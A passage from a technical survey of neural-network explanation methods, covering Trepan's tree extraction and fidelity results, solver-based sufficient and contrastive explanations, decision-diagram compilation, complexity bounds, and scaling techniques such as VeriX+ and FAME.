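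This is a PAC-style test with an error tolerance and a failure probability, published 25 years before Neider and Ghosh's pacX, but it applies to one node at a time. If every leaf had an error of at most 5%, the whole tree would too, because the tree's error is the average of the leaves' errors, weighted by how many inputs reach each leaf. Trepan's trees don't meet this condition because Craven and Shavlik capped them at 15 splits. When a tree reaches the cap, the remaining leaves take their majority class without having passed the test. If such a leaf receives 30% of inputs and is right on 70% of them, it adds nine percentage points to the tree's error.

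Even if all the leaves passed, the chance of at least one wrong pass would grow with the number of leaves. A tree with 15 two-way tests has 16 leaves, and if each had an independent 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong pass would be 56%. A stricter δ for each leaf would fix this, but some of the inputs that Trepan counts are not a fresh sample, because they are training examples that helped it choose the tests higher up in the tree.

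The invented inputs are a further obstacle, because Trepan draws them from its own model of the data and, as Craven points out, PAC guarantees hold only for samples from the real distribution. Real inputs without labels would be enough, because the network supplies the labels. Some fields have plenty of these inputs, such as the DNA sequences in molecular biology that have not yet been characterised.

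Craven also looked for a theorem that would guarantee a tree's fidelity. No efficient PAC algorithm was known for decision trees in general. Craven thought a variant called agnostic PAC learning suited rule extraction better, because it only requires the learner to come close to the best explanation of a given kind, such as the best tree with five tests. An agnostic algorithm existed for trees with two levels of tests, but the computation needed to extend it grew exponentially with depth.

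### Trepan against trees trained on the data

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 neurons. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease (303 patients, 13 features), recognising promoters (468 DNA sequences, 57 features), finding protein-coding regions of DNA (20,000 examples, 64 features) and predicting US Congress members' parties from their votes (435 members, 15 features). They compared Trepan with C4.5, the predecessor of C5.0, trained on the true labels. All percentages come from held-out examples, and size is the average number of tests in a tree.

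| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy; size | Trepan accuracy; size | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0%; 17.5 | 81.8%; 11.8 | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4%; 11.2 | 87.6%; 9.2 | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3%; 155.0 | 91.4%; 10.0 | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2%; 20.1 | 90.8%; 11.2 | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also beat the trees from ID2-of-3, which uses M-of-N tests but trains on the true labels, so the form of the tests alone doesn't explain the advantage. A tree can evidently predict heart disease better when it learns from a good network than when it learns from the patient records used to train that network. However, Craven chose tasks on which networks outperform trees, so there is little reason to expect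 the same gain elsewhere.

The sizes somewhat understate the complexity of Trepan's trees, because an M-of-N test can contain many conditions. Trepan's promoter trees have 23.8 conditions, compared with 11.2 for C4.5's. On protein coding, Trepan's trees are still much smaller, with 36 conditions to C4.5's 155.

It matters more to an auditor whether the tree repeats the network's mistakes. The share it repeats can be calculated from the published figures, because these tasks have two classes, so exactly one of the two is right whenever the tree and the network disagree. The trees reproduce about 90% of the network's errors on heart disease, 83% on voting, 58% on protein coding and only 40% on promoters. The promoter tree is 87.6% accurate, but it gives the correct answer in most of the cases where the network fails, so an auditor who relied on the tree would miss those failures.

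Craven's thesis allowed up to 31 tests and added two tasks: predicting which syllables of English words carry stress, and diagnosing faults on telephone lines. In the telephone task, Trepan had to describe groups of 20 networks, with more than 10,000 parameters per group on average. Fidelity was 91.0% on stress and 89.3% on telephone faults, and it rose on all four original tasks. On promoters it reached 89.1%, but the trees now averaged 105.5 conditions. Craven attributes their size to the promoter networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 features, which a small tree can't express.

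Fidelity gives every disagreement between a tree and its network the same weight, although reversing a clear decision matters more than differing on a close one. Craven also applied Trepan to a network that controls lifts in a simulated ten-storey building by deciding whether a lift should stop or continue. A tree with four tests made the same choice as the network about 89% of the time under the traffic pattern that supplied its training data, and 91% to 92% of the time under two other patterns. Most of the disagreements came where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally, so either choice would have done about as well.

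### How much the invented inputs help

Craven removed parts of Trepan one at a time to see what each contributed. M-of-N tests clearly helped. On promoters, a tree with a single M-of-N test had higher fidelity than much larger trees of single-feature tests. Growing the tree best-first rather than a level at a time made no noticeable difference to fidelity, though it gives the user finer control over the tree's size.

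Without invented inputs, fidelity was clearly lower on heart disease, stress and promoters. It changed little on voting or on protein coding, which already had 20,000 real examples. On telephone faults, removing the invented inputs raised fidelity from 89.3% to more than 95%. The features in that task depend heavily on one another, but Trepan picks each feature's value separately. It therefore produced combinations that rarely or never occur in practice, and fitted the tree to the network's answers on them.

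Trepan partly accounts for the dependence between features. When the training examples at a node differ significantly from those higher up, it re-estimates how often each value occurs, using only the examples at that node. In Craven's experiments, this made almost no difference. Drawing inputs uniformly, without any model of the data, was considerably worse on three of the six tasks, most of all on telephone faults. More labels therefore help only if the inputs resemble those the tree will be judged on.

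### Fidelity estimates without a bound

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real held-out examples, which avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs. This only estimates fidelity, and they report no bound on the error of any tree. For heart disease they used ten-fold cross-validation, training ten networks, extracting a tree from each and testing each tree on about 30 patients. The 94.1% fidelity is an average over the ten trees. It is a fair guide to how well the method works on this task, but a user relies on one tree. Even if that tree agreed with its network on all 30 patients, its true disagreement rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. The protein-coding trees had about 5,000 test examples each, enough to estimate fidelity to within about one percentage point if the examples are independent.

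Later work has continued to fit trees to a network's outputs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a black-box tree as a baseline in 2021 that is close to Trepan without the invented inputs, and Alsowail and colleagues used the same basic method in 2026. The 2021 baseline failed on the XOR task. Extra inputs alone would not fix this, because a greedy learner would still have no informative feature for its first test.

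The missing bound is easier to supply. Given enough real, unlabelled inputs, we can have the network label a fresh random sample and test the finished tree on it. A later method, TrePAC, aims to give extracted trees a PAC guarantee.

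## How can logic prove that an explanation always holds?

A proof rules out exceptions to a rule by assuming that one exists and showing that the network's weights make that exception impossible. Craven's subset queries needed such proofs, which were hard to get for networks with several layers.

### Validity intervals

One early method that worked on a whole network was validity interval analysis, presented in the mid-1990s by Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. It tests rules of the form "if every input lies in its given range, the class is C", in three steps:

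1. Give every neuron an interval of possible values. The inputs get the ranges in the rule, and the output gets the values that would mean a different class.
2. Narrow the intervals, layer by layer. A forward pass finds the smallest and largest sum that each neuron can receive. A backward pass finds which values in the earlier layer are compatible with the intervals in the later one.
3. If an interval becomes empty, no exception can exist and the rule is proved.

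Both passes use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints.

For the example neuron, the rule "if x1 and x2, the neuron fires" can be proved. When x1 and x2 are true, the sum is at least 6 whatever x3 and x4 are, but an exception would need a sum below 5. For the rule "if x1, the neuron fires", the sum can be as low as 4, so the analysis finds no contradiction and doesn't prove the rule. That rule is false, but the analysis can also fail to prove a true rule, because it treats each layer of weights separately.

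Suppose two inputs, x1 and x2, lie between 0 and 1, and three hidden neurons compute x1, x2 and x1 + x2. The output adds the first two neurons and subtracts the third, so it is always 0. We still can't prove from the intervals that the output stays below 0.5, because they allow all three hidden neurons to equal 1, which would make the output 1. No input actually produces those values.

Thrun tried the method on a network with five hidden neurons that modelled a robot arm, to find which joint angles keep the arm from hitting its table. The search started from a single arm position, for which the rule is trivially true, and widened the ranges of joint angles as long as the proof succeeded. One rule needed only upper limits on two joint angles and covered 17.1% of all positions. On average, 11 rules covered more than half of the positions, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%. The boundary between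 safe and unsafe positions is curved, so the boxes of joint angles must get smaller and smaller near it.

Thrun expected proofs to suit deep networks because the errors of approximate methods accumulate in them. But he called neural networks "their own best description" and doubted that every network has a compact set of accurate rules.

### Sufficient sets as prime implicants

Later work had the more modest goal of explaining one answer at a time. Marques-Silva traces this work to two research teams that started independently. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) defined prime implicant explanations. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) defined abductive explanations and computed them for neural networks. Both kinds of explanation are minimal sets of features whose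 values guarantee the answer.

In symbols, a set S of features is sufficient for the network's answer c = f(v) on an input v if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c

In logic, an implicant of a formula is an "and" clause that guarantees the formula is true, and a prime implicant is one that can't be shortened without losing that guarantee. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would guarantee it. Here the observation is the network's answer and the hypothesis is the set of feature values.

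Shih and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small classifier that decides university admissions from four yes/no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam passed and good grades. An applicant with all four gets in, and there are three explanations:

- work experience and good grades
- work experience, first application and exam
- first application, exam and good grades

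A first-time applicant with work experience, a failed exam and poor grades is rejected. The only explanation for the rejection is the failed exam together with the poor grades.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

To prove that a set is sufficient, Ignatiev and colleagues write the network as constraints and use a solver to search for a counterexample. Most of the constraints are linear equations. The difficulty is the activation function, which in many networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

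The encoding splits each neuron's weighted sum into a positive part y, which is the neuron's output, and a negative part s. A yes/no variable z forces one of them to be zero:

weighted sum + bias = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

if z = 1, then y = 0; if z = 0, then s = 0

For a neuron that computes ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 1), the input (1, 0) gives a sum of 1, so y = 1 and s = 0. The input (0, 1) gives a sum of −2, so y = 0 and s = 2. Without z, the solver could set y = 5 and s = 4 for the first input, and the constraints would no longer describe the network.

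The solver then looks for values that meet four conditions:

- the features in S keep their values
- every other feature stays within its allowed range
- all the network's constraints hold
- some other class scores at least as high as the original one

If no such values exist, S is sufficient. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample. A tie might not change the answer, but treating it as a change keeps the proof valid. Many networks end with a softmax step, which turns scores into probabilities. The encoding can omit this step because it doesn't change which score is highest.

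Two kinds of solver can do this. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers handle linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine true/false logic with arithmetic. Marques-Silva points out that both give exact answers, given enough time. Unlike Thrun's analysis, they analyze all the layers together, so they would immediately prove that the output in the three-neuron example stays below 0.5.

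Much of the solver's work comes from the z variables, since n of them allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) calculate upper limits for y and s in advance to help the solver. They also cut the range of a feature in half and simplify the network separately for each half. This reduced explanation times by up to about 40% for deeper networks but often didn't save time for small ones.

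The guarantee covers every combination of values in the allowed ranges, including combinations that never occur in practice. If the only counterexample is a patient who could not exist, the explanation must still include another feature to exclude that patient. Marques-Silva's survey describes work that adds constraints on which inputs are possible. These can shorten explanations, but the proof then depends on the constraints being correct.

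### Freeing features one at a time

To find a minimal set of features, Ignatiev and colleagues start with all the features fixed. They free each one in turn and ask the solver whether the prediction can now change. If it can, they fix the feature again; otherwise they leave it free. This takes one solver call per feature.

For the example neuron on the input 1, 1, 1, 1, the solver's question comes down to whether the lowest possible sum is still at least 5. The order in which the features are tried makes a difference:

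| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | x1: lowest sum 5, free | x2: 3, keep | x3: 3, keep | x4: 4, keep | {x2, x3, x4} |
| x4, x3, x2, x1 | x4: lowest sum 8, free | x3: 6, free | x2: 4, keep | x1: 2, keep | {x1, x2} |

Both results are minimal, but only the second is minimum. In the first order, x1 could be freed when it was tested, but freeing it made all the other features necessary.

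One pass is enough because a feature that was necessary when the method tested it is still necessary at the end. Freeing more features after the test can only give the answer more ways to change.

On images, the order in which pixels are freed largely determines what the explanation looks like. When Ignatiev and colleagues freed the pixels of a handwritten digit from the top left to the bottom right, the explanation kept the bottom of the image. That explanation is logically correct but, as they acknowledge, gives little idea of why the network recognised the digit. They suggest starting with the pixels far from the centre, or with the dark ones. Someone who reads only one explanation could easily mistake the effect of the order for evidence that the network relies more on some pixels than others.

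### Contrastive explanations

A sufficient set shows why the network gave its answer. A rejected loan applicant may be more interested in what would have led to a different one. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that can change the answer if their values change and all the others stay the same. A set Y passes the first part of this test, in the form given in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023), if

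there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ c

Suppose the example neuron receives the input 1, 1, 1, 0, for a sum of 8. Turning x1 off lowers the sum to 4, so {x1} is a contrastive explanation. The only other one is {x2, x3}, because turning off x2 or x3 alone leaves 6, but turning off both leaves 4. The minimal sufficient sets for this input are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}.

Each of these sufficient sets is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, which means that it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. A set that missed {x2, x3}, for instance, would leave both features free to change, and the neuron could stop firing. A set that hits every contrastive explanation is sufficient because the features left free include no combination that can change the answer. The contrastive explanations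 are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets. Ignatiev and colleagues derive this two-way relationship from results that Reiter proved in the 1980s about diagnosing faults.

This duality makes it possible to list all the explanations of an answer, which partly solves the problem of the arbitrary order. The 2018 paper uses the same idea to find a minimum explanation. Each time the solver finds a counterexample to a proposed set, at least one of the features changed in the counterexample must belong to the explanation. The method records these features and next proposes the smallest set that contains at least one feature from every record. The first proposal without a counterexample is minimum, since any smaller set would contain no feature from at least one record. In the worst case, however, the number of solver questions grows exponentially with the number of features.

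### How long the first explanations were

Ignatiev and colleagues tested their 2018 method on 12 small datasets with 9 to 32 features. The networks had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. On average, a minimal explanation kept 60.5% of the features, with averages for individual datasets between 28.5% and 86.7%. Length also varied within datasets, and in one with 14 features, explanations ranged from one feature to all 14.

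On the nine datasets where the search for minimum explanations finished, they averaged 52.6% of the features, compared with about 58% for minimal explanations. Minimum explanations are only slightly smaller and much harder to find, and Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that minimal explanations are the better choice.

They also trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart. The images had 784 pixels, and a minimal explanation kept 63.9% of them on average, or about 500. A person can hardly use a list that long as an explanation, even though it is proven to guarantee the answer. No search for a minimum explanation finished within an hour. Later tools such as VeriX+ and FAME handle larger networks. Accepting a high probability that the answer stays the same, instead of a proof, can also give shorter explanations.

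Shorter explanations do not necessarily mean a better method. Shih and colleagues explained how a simple probabilistic classifier identified a US Congress member as a Republican from 16 votes. The classification had 30 minimal explanations, the shortest of which used nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks on the same task and got explanations of three to five votes for the same politician. They suggest that networks may generalise better. But the two methods explained different classifiers, so the shorter explanations may only mean that the networks relied on fewer votes.

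### Explanations that are not boxes

A sufficient set fixes each of its features at one exact value. This works for yes/no features, but an explanation that fixes cholesterol at 233 doesn't apply to a patient with 234. Interval explanations allow each feature a range, as Thrun's rules did, but they can't express a relationship between features, such as a cholesterol limit that depends on age.

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues compare kinds of explanation in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, using a network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4. The network assigns the input x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 3 to class 1. The minimal sufficient set is "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3", which covers only a line through the cube of possible inputs. Their interval explanation, "x1 is at least 1 and x3 is at least 3", covers 19% of the cube. "x1 + x3 is at least 4" also guarantees class 1 and covers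 half the cube.

The weights imply that the network returns class 1 exactly when 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2, which is true of about 91% of inputs. A wider box than the chosen one, with x3 at least 2, would be valid and cover 37.5% of inputs. But the class boundary is slanted, so no single box can match it.

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, obtain such conditions with Craig interpolation. Suppose two statements, A and B, can't both be true. An interpolant is a third statement that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only the variables that A and B share. For an explanation, A and B are:

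- A: the input has these exact values.
- B: the network's constraints hold, and the answer is not class c.

The two statements share only the input features, so the interpolant is a condition on the features alone. It is true of the original input because it follows from A. Every other input that satisfies it also gets class c, because the interpolant contradicts B. In the three-input example, "x1 + x3 is at least 4" is an interpolant. The solver can construct an interpolant from its proof that A and B contradict each other.

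Labbaf and colleagues compared the three types of explanation on a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features:

| Explanation | Solver calls | Features no longer fixed at one value | Equations and inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient set | 13 | 38% | 8.1 |
| Intervals | 40.4 | 79% | 9.3 |
| Interpolant | 1 | 100% | 51.0 |

The interpolants needed the fewest solver calls and freed every feature, but they did not contain the interval explanations. In pairwise comparisons, each type covered some inputs that the other missed.

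Labbaf and colleagues call the interpolants more meaningful, but 51 inequalities about 13 features are hard to read. Removing every unnecessary inequality reduced the average to between four and seven for three of the five interpolation algorithms they tried. This step did not finish within the two-hour limit for their larger networks, one of which classified digits with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons. The result also depends heavily on the algorithm. The most conservative one returned a formula that covered only the original input, while the least conservative produced over 67,000 inequalities per digit.

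### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

All these methods run new solver queries for every input. Compilation instead translates the whole network once into a form that makes many later queries easy to answer. The usual form is an ordered binary decision diagram, which is like a decision tree that tests the features in a fixed order and merges identical branches.

For the example neuron, only the running sum matters after each test. A tree that tests x1 first needs seven tests, two of them on x4. Both x4 tests lead to the same outcomes, so the diagram merges them into one and needs six tests. The saving grows quickly with the number of features. "At least 5 of these 10" takes 252 clauses as a DNF but 30 tests as a diagram, because the diagram only needs to record how many conditions have held so far.

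Compilation suits binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Each neuron in such a network checks whether at least k of its n conditions hold. According to *BDD4BNN* (2021), the diagram for one neuron has a size of order (n − k) × k. Combining the neurons' diagrams gives a single diagram that matches the whole network on every input. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) also compile binary networks into a more general type of diagram and report that the resulting diagrams are compact.

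The finished diagram is an exact global explanation, though usually too large to read. Counting the inputs that get a given class takes time proportional to the diagram's size. One can also combine the diagram with that of a surrogate and count the inputs on which they disagree, which gives the surrogate's exact fidelity without sampling when all inputs are equally likely. Shi and colleagues used their diagrams to measure how easily small changes to an image alter a network's output. Two networks trained on the same handwritten digits both had very high accuracy but differed greatly in robustness.

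Building the diagram is the difficult step. Shih and colleagues prove that compilation is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, which are much simpler than networks, so probably no method is fast in every case. The diagram can also grow exponentially with the number of features. Their classifier for the 16 Congress votes was an easy case, with a diagram of 630 nodes for 65,536 possible inputs. Its answers had 506 minimal explanations in total.

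Binarized networks can also do without compilation, since their constraints are already close to pure logic. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) use solvers to find minimal sufficient sets of pixels for networks whose neurons send yes/no pulses over time. Their networks for classifying all ten digits had 32 to 128 hidden neurons and were 85% to 92% accurate. They note that a binary network needs considerably more neurons than an ordinary one to reach acceptable accuracy.

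### Guaranteeing the confidence as well

A sufficient set guarantees the class but not how confident the model is in it. The explanation for an answer given with 98% confidence can also cover inputs on which the model is almost undecided. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, therefore calculate the lowest confidence among all the inputs that an explanation covers. They have the solver find the lowest possible score rather than check whether the class can change.

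Their version of the deletion algorithm frees a feature only if this lowest score stays above a limit chosen by the user. In the example neuron, the score is the sum. On the input 1, 1, 1, 1, the set {x2, x3, x4} guarantees a sum of only 5, which is just enough to fire. Suppose the user requires at least 6. The algorithm goes through the features in the same order as before, from x1 to x4, but now keeps x1, frees x2, keeps x3 and frees x4. The resulting set, {x1, x3}, guarantees a higher sum with one feature fewer.

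Chagas and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. One task was detecting spam from 57 features. For emails that the model assigned to the positive class, its confidence averaged 92%, but ordinary explanations, which averaged 13.3 features, guaranteed an average confidence of only 52%. Raising that guarantee to 89% required an average of 19.1 features. Across four tasks, between 1% and 34% of the explanations could be replaced by one of the same length with a stronger guarantee.

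They did not test neural networks, but they expect the method to work for other models that output confidence scores. The ReLU encoding should make this possible for neural networks, because the class scores are already variables in the constraints and a MILP solver can minimise the gap between them. But finding the smallest gap is at least as hard as checking whether it can fall to zero, so the method would not make large networks any easier to explain.

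## How large a network can proof-based explanation handle?

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues explained networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. Researchers have since proved explanations for networks with millions of weights, mostly by making the proof cover fewer inputs or by accepting explanations that are longer than necessary.

### Worst-case results

Each time a method tries to free a feature, a solver has to decide whether some allowed input changes the network's answer. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that such questions are NP-complete for ReLU networks. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) give this result as the main obstacle to proving explanations for large networks. A counterexample is quick to check, but unless P = NP, no method can settle every such question in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.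 A solver may still finish quickly on some images and time out on others.

Finding an input that makes a network fire can be hard even when the network is simple. *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) shows this using 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether any assignment makes every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "v1 or not v2 or v3". The paper's network has one hidden threshold neuron per clause and an output neuron that fires only if every hidden neuron does. Finding an input that makes this network fire is the same as solving the 3-SAT problem, even though the network's weights are all −1, 0 or 1.

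If the weights can be large, two hidden neurons are enough to make the problem NP-hard. With the example neuron's weights, one hidden neuron can fire when 4x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x4 is at least 5 and the other when it is at least 6. If the output neuron fires only when the first does and the second doesn't, the sum must be exactly 5, which happens only for the inputs (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1). With many large weights, finding a selection that adds up to an exact total is another well-known NP-hard problem.

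Finding a minimum sufficient set is harder still. Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that it is Σ2p-hard for neural networks. The class Σ2p contains questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every response, something holds?" The choice here is a set of at most k features, and the responses are the values the other features can take. Even if a solver answered every query instantly, searching through the possible sets would still be difficult, which is another reason to settle for a minimal set. Accepting a high probability instead of certainty doesn't make the worst case easier, since that version is NP^PP-hard, which is at least as difficult.

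Short global rules are no easier to find. Golea showed in the 1990s that extracting minimal rules is hard in the worst case, even for simple networks.

### Networks with few neurons per layer

The two-neuron network above is hard only when its weights are large. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that calculates the probability that a threshold network outputs 1 when each yes/no feature is independently on with a known probability. The algorithm is fast when the weights are moderate and each hidden layer has few neurons.

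The algorithm goes through the features one at a time and tracks the running sum of each neuron in the first hidden layer, but not which features produced it. With 100 features and two hidden neurons whose thresholds are 50, it needs a table of about 100 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 entries, although there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs. With ten such neurons, the table would need about 10¹⁹ entries. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it depends on how large the thresholds are and not just on how many digits it takes to write them.

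Liu and colleagues use these probabilities themselves as rules, but the same calculation could check whether a set of features is sufficient. If the features in the set are fixed and each of the others is on half the time, the set is sufficient for the answer 1 exactly when the probability of that answer is 1.

### Cheap bounds before the solver

Calling the solver only when a simpler check fails can save time on networks with wider layers. In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) first pass intervals forward through the network, much as Thrun did. In their example, the input is x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, and the two classes score 1.4 and 0.4. If x2 can rise to 0.5, the intervals for the scores are 1.1 to 1.7 and 0.4 to 1.0. These don't overlap, so the method can free x2 without the solver.

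Even when the intervals overlap, they can simplify the solver's task. A neuron whose sum is certain to be positive, or certain not to be, no longer needs a yes/no variable in the constraints. This removed about half or more of these variables for all but the smallest network.

The method returns the same explanations as the 2018 method, and its proofs still cover all inputs. On a handwritten-digit network with six layers of eight neurons, the time per image fell from about 460 seconds to 126. Almost all of the remaining time went to computing bounds and rewriting constraints rather than to the solver. On several smaller networks, this extra work made the method slower than the 2018 method. None of the networks had more than about 100 neurons.

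### Limiting the proof to a radius

Larger networks became feasible when researchers stopped requiring the proof to hold over all inputs. With a perturbation radius r, a set S is sufficient for the answer c on an input v if

for every input x: if |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ r for all i, and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c

The free features can now move only a little, so many neurons can't switch between positive and negative sums. For example, the earlier neuron computes ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 1). If x1 and x2 can take any value from 0 to 1, its sum ranges from −2 to 1, and the solver must consider both the positive and negative cases. Within a radius of 0.05 around the input (1, 0), the sum stays between 0.85 and 1.15, so only the positive case is possible.

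VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023) and its successor VeriX+ work this way. VeriX starts with the pixels that affect the network's output least, since those are the ones it can most likely free. When Bassan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, the explanations averaged 153 pixels, compared with 231 when the method took the pixels in the order they appear in the image.

VeriX+ reduces the number of solver calls by testing features in groups. According to *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), it checks whether half of the remaining features can be freed at once. If they can, one query is enough for that half. If not, VeriX+ splits the half and tries again. The result is the same as testing the features one at a time.

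The proof does not cover changes larger than the radius r, so a small radius can make an explanation look better than it is. Bassan and colleagues found that explanations of digits averaged 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007, 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. At a radius of zero, the empty set would be sufficient. Explanation lengths are therefore comparable only when the radius is the same, and comparing them does not show whether guarantees this narrow are useful.

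### Merging neurons

Bassan and colleagues make each query easier by running it on a smaller network. Suppose two hidden neurons always output between 0.9 and 1 within the radius, and feed the next neuron with weights 3 and 2. Together they contribute between 4.5 and 5. The method deletes both neurons and adds that interval to the next neuron's sum. The smaller network then returns a range for each class score that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, the explanation also holds for the original network.

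If the ranges overlap, the method takes a counterexample from the reduced network and runs it on the original. If the original network's answer changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise the counterexample came from the merging, so the method restores some neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10 percentage points at a time.

In a simplified example from the paper, fixing one feature of a small network and merging three hidden neurons gives ranges of 17 to 59 for the predicted class and 4 to 28 for the other. Because these ranges overlap, they don't establish whether the feature is sufficient for the prediction. Merging only two of the neurons narrows the ranges to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap, and this proves that the feature is sufficient.

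Bassan and colleagues tested this on networks for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The standard method in the table tests one feature at a time on the full network. The last two columns show the average explanation length when both methods had to stop after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively.

| Task | Radius | Time, standard | Time, merging | Pixels at time limit, standard | Pixels at time limit, merging |
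|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Merging cuts the time by 36% to 56%. The explanations are shorter only because of the time limit, since Bassan and colleagues prove that both methods reach the same set if they run to the end. That proof also assumes that the verifier can settle every query on the full network. Many verifiers use approximate bounds for speed, in which case the final set is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

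These networks are much larger than those of Gomes and colleagues. The MNIST network has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network has about 4.2 million weights. But Bassan and colleagues used a tenth of the radius for the CIFAR-10 proofs because that network was not very robust. Even with merging, explaining a single traffic sign took almost three hours.

### Freeing many pixels at once

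FAME, published in March 2026, is designed to avoid testing features in sequence. It can't test each feature separately and free all those that pass, because features that are unimportant on their own can matter together. On the input 1, 1, 1, 1, the example neuron has a sum of 9, and it fires at 5 or more. Freeing x1 alone can lower the sum to 5, and freeing x2 alone can lower it to 7, so both pass. Freeing both can lower it to 3, which is too low for the neuron to fire.

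FAME can identify many necessary features in parallel. If freeing a feature in addition to those already free lets the answer change, that feature must stay fixed, no matter how many others the method frees later.

To free features together, FAME needs to know how much each one can contribute to a change of answer. It uses CROWN, a method that replaces the network with linear bounds. For each competing class i, CROWN finds a linear function of the input that is never lower than the score of class i minus the score of the predicted class. Let bᵢ be the value of this function on the original input, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that freeing feature j can add to it. The certificate for a batch A of features is:

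Φ(A) = the largest value, over all competing classes i, of bᵢ + (the sum of cᵢⱼ for all j in A)

If Φ(A) is at most 0, no competing class can overtake the predicted one, and FAME can free the whole batch of features. The contributions add up, so the certificate covers every combination of changes to those features.

We can think of −bᵢ as how far neuron i's sum may fall, and cᵢⱼ as how much freeing input j can lower it. In the example neuron, the sum may fall by 4, from 9 to 5, and freeing x1 to x4 can lower it by 4, 2, 2 and 1 respectively. The method can free x4 and x2, which together lower the sum by at most 3, and this leaves {x1, x3} as the explanation. It can't free both x1 and x2, because that could lower the sum by 6.

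With several competing classes, each class has its own budget, and finding the largest batch of features that fits within every budget is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule. At each step, it calculates the largest share of any class's budget that each feature would use, and picks the feature for which this share is smallest. In a single round, the greedy rule was roughly ten times faster than an exact solver, and its explanations were at most about nine features longer.

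The bounds become loose when every pixel can vary, and the budget may then be zero from the start. FAME therefore calculates the bounds assuming at most m features change, and frees no more than about m features. It then recalculates the bounds with those features free and looks for another batch. Finally, it tests the remaining features one by one. The result is always sufficient, but it may not be minimal, because the bounds may be too loose to show that a feature is unnecessary. A final run of VeriX+ with an exact solver can remove such features.

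Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four networks, at a radius of 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. The averages leave out images whose class can't change within the radius. Each cell gives the number of features in the explanation and the time per image:

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280; 13.9 s | 225; 8.8 s | 224; 13.7 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 160; 56.7 s | 122; 5.6 s | 114; 33.8 s |
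| GTSRB-FC | 313; 56.2 s | 333; 5.3 s | 333; 9.3 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338; 185.0 s | 322; 7.4 s | 322; 138.1 s |

The FC networks are fully connected, with two hidden layers of only ten neurons. The CNNs have roughly 800 to 1,100 neurons and are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image.

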